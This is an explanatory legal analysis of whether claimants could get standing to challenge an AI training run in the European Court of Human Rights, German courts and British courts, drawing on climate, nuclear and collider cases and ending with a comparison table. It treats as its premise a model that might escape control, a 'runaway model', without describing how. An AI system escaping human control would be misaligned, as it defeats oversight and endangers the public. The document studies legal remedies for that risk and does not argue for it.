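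Someone challenging an AI training run would face further problems in Strasbourg. The judges in the Swiss climate case relied on decades of agreed science and on targets that Switzerland had set for itself. There is no comparable agreement about how likely a model is to escape control. A claim would be much stronger if a state had passed a licensing law and then failed to enforce it, so licensing could help claimants in this way.

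The Court may also limit the route for associations to climate change. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), which concerned the illegal dumping and burning of waste near Naples, it refused to let associations use that route. It did find that Italy had violated the right to life of individuals living in the affected area, and it did not require them to prove that the waste had caused their illnesses. An AI safety group would have to argue that a runaway model is more like climate change than local pollution because it endangers all humanity and future generations.

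Where the complainant lives also matters. On the day of the Swiss climate decision, the Court held that six young Portuguese people could bring their climate complaint only against their own country, not against 32 others. Someone in Lisbon therefore probably could not complain to the Court about Britain's failure to control a training run in London, and nobody could bring a case there against the United States, which has not signed the Convention.

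Winning at the European Court of Human Rights would not stop a training run either. The Court ruled against Switzerland over climate change more than seven years after a group of Swiss women first wrote to their government, and it left the country to choose its own climate measures. The Court can issue emergency orders, but it refused one against the Large Hadron Collider in August 2008.

### A reactor on the Rhine

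German constitutional law gives licensing procedure more weight. In the early 1970s a power company planned a reactor at Mülheim-Kärlich, near Koblenz. The company moved the reactor building by about 70 metres after discovering a geological fault, and officials let construction go ahead without reopening the plan to public objections. A woman who lived about seven kilometres away asked the courts to halt the work.

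The Federal Constitutional Court ruled against her in December 1979. But it held that the state has a duty to protect life, that the licensing procedure for reactors is one way it does so, and that officials who ignore a procedural rule made for that purpose may violate a neighbour's fundamental rights. Two of the judges, Helmut Simon and Hermann Heußner, would have decided in her favour.

The siting problem did eventually close the plant. In September 1988 the Federal Administrative Court cancelled its first licence because officials had not properly reassessed the earthquake risk after the move. The plant had been in commercial operation for about a year and never restarted.

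Under the example licence law, this reasoning would help the resident if the agency had skipped a hearing or safety study meant to protect people like her. In Germany, a claimant normally has to rely on a rule that protects her and not only the general public, so much would depend on the wording of the licence law. A duty to prevent harm to "people near the site" would help her more than a duty to protect national security.

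The same court is fairly willing to hear claims about harm that many people share. In its climate decision of 24 March 2021, the day before the judgment in *Carvalho*, it held that individuals could challenge Germany's climate law even though it affected enormous numbers of people. The claimants partly won, because the law postponed too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030. The complaints in the two cases were very similar, and the judgments show how much depends on the test for standing.

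Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered how likely a harm must be in its 1978 decision on the Kalkar reactor. It held that the law must reduce the risk of catastrophe until it is practically inconceivable, but that everyone must bear whatever uncertainty remains beyond the limits of human knowledge. The German complaint against the Large Hadron Collider failed because the claimant could not coherently explain how the danger would arise. Someone challenging an AI training run could probably give that explanation using published test results, though the developer would argue that the remaining risk is one that everyone must bear.

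### Sufficient interest in Britain

British courts have the most open approach to standing of the courts considered here. In England and Wales, a person who wants a judge to review an official decision must have a "sufficient interest" in the matter, and Scottish courts apply a similar test. The claimant does not need to have suffered an injury. Judges mainly want to keep out busybodies, and they consider the seriousness of the alleged breach, the claimant's record and whether anyone else is likely to sue.

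In 1993 a judge let Greenpeace challenge permits for a nuclear reprocessing plant at Sellafield in Cumbria. The group had about 2,500 supporters in the area, and the judge thought its expertise would produce a better argument than a private individual's. Greenpeace lost on the merits. The following year, judges let the World Development Movement, an anti-poverty group, challenge British aid for a dam in Malaysia, although nobody in the group would gain or lose from the aid. They ruled it unlawful.

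In *Walton v Scottish Ministers* (2012), Lord Hope justified this approach with the example of wind turbines that would block an osprey's route to its fishing grounds. He wrote that somebody must be able to object, because the osprey cannot. In the United States, by contrast, Justice Scalia thought it absurd that a zoo's elephant keeper might sue over elephants in Sri Lanka.

The expert and the safety group would therefore have a reasonable chance of being granted standing by a London court. But a general interest in good government may not be enough. In 2022 two judges held that the Good Law Project, a campaign group, lacked standing to challenge the way ministers had filled senior posts during the pandemic, because its aims were so broadly worded that relying on them would let it sue over anything.

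The main filter is the permission stage, where the claimant must persuade a judge, before any full hearing, that she has an arguable case with a realistic prospect of success. Under a law passed in 2015, the judge must normally refuse permission if the outcome for her would very probably have been much the same without the official's mistake. She must also sue promptly, and within three months at most. If she waited that long after the agency granted a licence, the 100-day run would be nearly over. The loser usually pays the winner's legal costs, which can deter a small charity more than any rule on standing.

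If she relied on human rights, the test would be narrower, because the Human Rights Act 1998 lets only a "victim" sue, as the European Court of Human Rights defines that term.

A claimant in Britain would have no government decision to challenge, because as of December 2026 no British statute requires a developer to get permission before training a model. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with the companies and has no legal power to block them, so a decision not to test one would not change anyone's rights. A judge also cannot order Parliament to pass a licensing law.

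She could challenge planning permission for a data centre. In 2025 two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, did this over a site in Buckinghamshire, objecting to the energy and water it would use. Such a case might delay the building, but as in the American suits over xAI's turbines, the judge would have no reason to consider the model.

If Parliament adopted the example licence law, outsiders would probably gain more from it in Britain than they would from the same statute in the United States. The safety group could challenge the first licence without finding a member who lived nearby.

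| Courts | Harm that everyone shares | How likely the harm must be | Associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | Can count if it is concrete and personal, but abstract complaints fail | "Certainly impending" or a "substantial risk" | Must name a member who could sue, or show direct interference with their own work |
| EU courts | Defeats the claim, because the claimant must stand out from everyone else | Cases usually fail before this matters | Can sue if legislation gives them procedural powers, if members could sue, or if their own position is affected |
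| European Court of Human Rights | Individuals need unusually intense exposure | Serious, specific and imminent in the nuclear cases; more flexible for climate change | Can sue over climate change, but could not over waste dumping |
| German courts | No bar to a constitutional complaint | Claimants must explain the danger coherently, and everyone must tolerate the risk that remains after proper precautions | Recognised environmental groups can challenge many permits, but cannot make a constitutional complaint for the public |
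| British courts | No bar if the claimant has a serious interest | No fixed level, but the case must be arguable | Often accepted if they have relevant expertise or a record of work on the issue |
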